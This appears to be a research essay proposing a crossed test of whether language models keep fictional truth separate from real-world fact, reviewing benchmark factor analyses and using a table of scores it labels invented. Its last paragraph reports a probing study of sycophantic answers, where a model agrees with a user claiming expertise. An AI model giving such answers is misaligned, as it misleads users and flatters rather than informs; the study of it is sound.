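Burnell, Hao and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on different tasks rise and fall together. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, and which together accounted for 82% of the differences in the models' scores.

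The tasks included questions about a book or film script in the model's context, and WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge. Both belonged mainly to the comprehension factor, with loadings (measures of how closely a task follows a factor) of 0.86 and 0.82. This would be expected if both relied on a single capacity. But TruthfulQA, which tests factual knowledge by checking whether models repeat popular misconceptions, belonged to the reasoning factor. Factual knowledge may therefore not be a single capacity in these data.

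None of the tasks asked a model to write a story. The models date from 2020 to early 2023, and 29 models is a small sample for this method, so the result is mainly of historical interest. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one general factor instead of three. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this disagreement to argue that factor analysis works only with tests that cover nearly every relevant ability.

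More recent studies also find a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. The paper describes this as a limitation of the benchmarks, since many of them measure the same thing.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies a related method, principal component analysis, to the scores behind Epoch's capabilities index. The method finds weighted sums of scores, called components, that capture as much of the variation among models as possible. The first component captured about half the variation. The benchmarks with the largest weights in it mostly test science, mathematics and programming, and none of them tests storytelling. A much weaker second component was high for models that did well at carrying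 out tasks on a computer and badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as a description of Anthropic's Claude models.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all the tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

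A correlation between storytelling and factual scores is weak evidence about whether the two abilities are separable, mainly because a third factor can raise both. If a developer adds more novels and more encyclopedia articles to the training data every year, both scores will rise together across its models, even if no part of the network serves both abilities.

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. It also warns that comparing models released years apart inflates these correlations, because such models differ on almost any task.

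Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing the two abilities directly, since their tests cover both factual recall and narrative comprehension. Across 15 models, scores for different cognitive abilities generally correlated above 0.7. However, scores on the group of tasks that includes both abilities ranged from about 27 for T5 to 69 for GPT-4. When models differ that much, almost any two scores will be correlated. A more useful comparison would use models of the same size and age with different training data.

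### The crossed test

A better test would ask about each sentence twice, once in a story and once in the world. Four sentences cover the possible combinations for Anna's story:

| Sentence | In the story | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| The Tiber runs through Rome. | True | True |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. | True | False |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | False | True |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. | False | False |

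The score would be pair accuracy, so a sentence counts only if the model gets it right both times. A model that ignored the story and always answered about the real world would get only the first and last sentences right both times and score 50%, as would a model that always answered from the story. Only a model that distinguishes what is true in the story from what is true in the real world can do much better.

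Existing studies often leave out some of the four combinations, as Ying and colleagues did when they tested famous plots.

True-or-false questions can't test everything, so the full test also needs three types of open questions. Some can be answered from the story alone, such as what Anna carries up the tower. Others require only facts about the real world, such as which river runs through Rome. The third type requires both, such as which river Anna might cross on her way.

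Narrative competence includes writing stories, so the model should also write the next scene for each item. Before reading any of the scenes, the researchers would list the constraints a good scene must meet. For instance, Anna can't walk along the Seine or meet a character who died in the first chapter.

Two further sets of questions help explain failures. One repeats the combined questions but adds the missing fact to the text, for example by mentioning that the Tiber flows through the city. A model that fails without the added fact but passes with it lacked the fact or didn't recall it, but could use it in the story. Wang and colleagues did something similar with a version of LLaMA 2 that had no assistant training. Giving it the relevant knowledge improved its answers, and explaining how that knowledge applied to the question improved them more. With both, it reached about 90% of the performance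 of the version trained as an assistant.

One set of questions is about a story, and the other is about a news report of the same length that contains the answers. A model that fails on both sets has trouble using a text, whether or not it is a story. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake a general weakness with long texts for a lack of narrative competence.

Researchers should also adjust the difficulty until an unaltered model scores about 70% on each type of question. That leaves room for every score to rise or fall, and makes it less likely that scores on one type will fall first just because its questions are harder.

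### What each hypothesis predicts

Three hypotheses are worth testing. The first is that a model uses one capacity to work out what is true both in a story and in the world. The second is that it has two capacities, and that storytelling has its own background knowledge. The third is that storytelling depends on the same stored facts as factual answers but also uses skills of its own.

| Change to the model | One capacity | Two capacities | Storytelling built on knowledge |
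|---|---|---|---|
| A change that ruins answers about real background | Story and combined answers fail too | Story and combined answers survive | Story answers survive; combined answers fail unless the text supplies the fact |
| A change that ruins answers about the story | Background answers fail too | Background answers survive | Background answers survive |

Neither the second row nor a crossing can separate the last two hypotheses. Even if storytelling is built on knowledge, a model with fewer facts but much better narrative skills could score higher on stories and lower on facts. The deciding case is a model that can no longer answer questions about certain facts but still tells stories that need them.

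Memory research provides a precedent. In the 1960s, the leading theory held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. A patient known as HM fitted this theory because after brain surgery he could still repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet he learned new material for the long term normally. When Shallice heard about KF, he told his colleague that such a case was theoretically impossible. A language model that could no longer name Rome's river but still wrote stories in which a character in Rome crosses the Tiber would similarly surprise anyone who thinks storytelling depends on factual knowledge.

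Researchers could apply the test to models trained on different text. They might train several models on the same 1.5 billion words, then train some on another 500 million words of novels, others on encyclopedia articles and the rest on software manuals, with the same amount of added text for each. The models trained on manuals would show how much any extra text changes the scores. Researchers would need to train several models on each mixture, all with the same settings, so that neither chance nor learning speed could explain a crossing.

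The first change in the table is removing facts from a model, most simply by disconnecting its database of facts. Davies notes that neuropsychologists assume healthy minds are all organised the same way, and that damage removes parts without adding new ones. Models trained on different texts may be organised differently, which would break the first assumption when researchers compare them. Disconnecting a database meets both assumptions, because researchers test the same model before and after removing the database.

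Researchers could train one probe on what is true in the stories and another on what is true in the world, using sentences that cover all four combinations of true and false. The most important sentences place the tower in Rome or Paris, because the two probes should disagree on them. Researchers could then push the model's activity along each probe's direction. If the model has two capacities, pushing along the world probe's direction should change where the model says the real tower is, but not where Anna goes or which river she crosses. If storytelling is built on knowledge, Anna's tower should stay in Rome, but changing what the model represents as true about Rome's rivers should also change which river she crosses. If there is only one capacity, it should be hard to change one kind of judgement without changing the other.

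Ying and colleagues have already done something like the first half of this test. They erased the information that a simple probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. New probes trained afterwards did no better than guessing on the erased kind, but worked perfectly on the kinds they were trained on. So a probe can still read truth about the real world after researchers erase truth about plots, and vice versa. This double dissociation in what a probe can read doesn't show that the model's answers would separate in the same way.

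### A worked example

Suppose that researchers run the crossed test on models that use a database of facts, and get these invented scores:

| Model | Story | Background | Combined | Combined, with the fact supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Novels in place of some encyclopedia text | 80 | 62 | 70 | 84 |
| Larger model | 82 | 81 | 80 | 86 |
| Original with its database disconnected | 69 | 30 | 33 | 74 |

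Training on novels raises the story score by 10 points and lowers the background score by 8. This rules out the explanation that both scores simply rise with a single shared resource. The larger model scores higher than the original on both measures. Together, these results form a reversed association, which also rules out a single setting that raises one score while lowering the other.

The last row is the most informative. Disconnecting the database lowers the model's score by 40 points on background questions but by only one on story questions, which is hard to reconcile with one capacity. If storytelling had its own background knowledge, the combined score should have stayed near 70, but it falls to 33 and recovers to 74 when the text supplies the missing facts. The model can still work out what Anna's story requires, but it needs the same facts it uses to answer questions about the real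 Rome. These results favour the hypothesis that storytelling is built on knowledge.

Someone who believes in one capacity could reply that disconnecting a database takes away information, not an ability, and that the model still uses the same ability to answer every type of question. This reply is reasonable, and the questions about news reports are the best way to test it. If training on novels improves answers about news reports as much as answers about stories, the model may only have become better at using a text. If only the answers about stories improve, the model has probably learned something specific to stories.

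### Threats to the test

A model may have been trained on the story used in a test. It can answer from memory whether Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor, so that question tests stored knowledge about a book. New stories avoid this problem. Researchers can check each item by asking the question without the story and dropping the item if the model still answers correctly. The tower in Rome would be a poor item, because newer models may have been trained on research that uses the same example.

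Even in a new story, some details have no agreed answer, such as whether the park moves to Rome with the tower. Several people should therefore answer each question first, much as several people checked the errors in FlawedFictions, and the researchers should keep only the questions on which the answers agree.

Judges may prefer a graceful scene that contradicts the story to a clumsy one without mistakes. This would be a particular problem when comparing a model trained on novels with one trained on an encyclopedia, because the first will probably write better prose whether or not it follows the story better. Checking each scene against the prepared list helps. Researchers can also give judges polished scenes with errors and plain scenes without them, and exclude judges who prefer the polished ones.

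Accuracy can fail to show damage in a strong model because the model still answers nearly every question correctly. Yeates and colleagues note that scores with an upper or lower limit, such as accuracy, can create a dissociation where there is only one process, or conceal one where there are several. If a change lowers the probability of the right answer from 99.9% to 90%, a model that always chooses the most likely answer will still get the question right. Measuring the probabilities would reveal the change, as would asking harder questions, such as those about longer stories and less familiar places.

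Finally, the wording of a question can reveal which answer the researchers want. A model that answers correctly when the question includes "in the story" may not be able to keep story and fact apart without that cue. One solution is to use the same question in both settings and change only who asks it. If the story places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should answer "Rome" when a stranger in the story asks Anna where the tower is, and "Paris" when the user interrupts the story to plan a holiday and asks the same question.

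The user's opinions are another cue. Ying and colleagues tested this with sycophantic answers, which a model gives to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on other kinds of truth, including fictional truth, detected these answers to some extent in the version of Llama 3 70B without assistant training, with an AUROC of 0.74. In the assistant version, the AUROC was 0.62, which is closer to guessing. Assistant training therefore seems to change how a model represents sycophantic answers. Researchers should run the crossed test on both versions of a model, since a separation that appears only in the assistant may reflect what it has learned about users' expectations.
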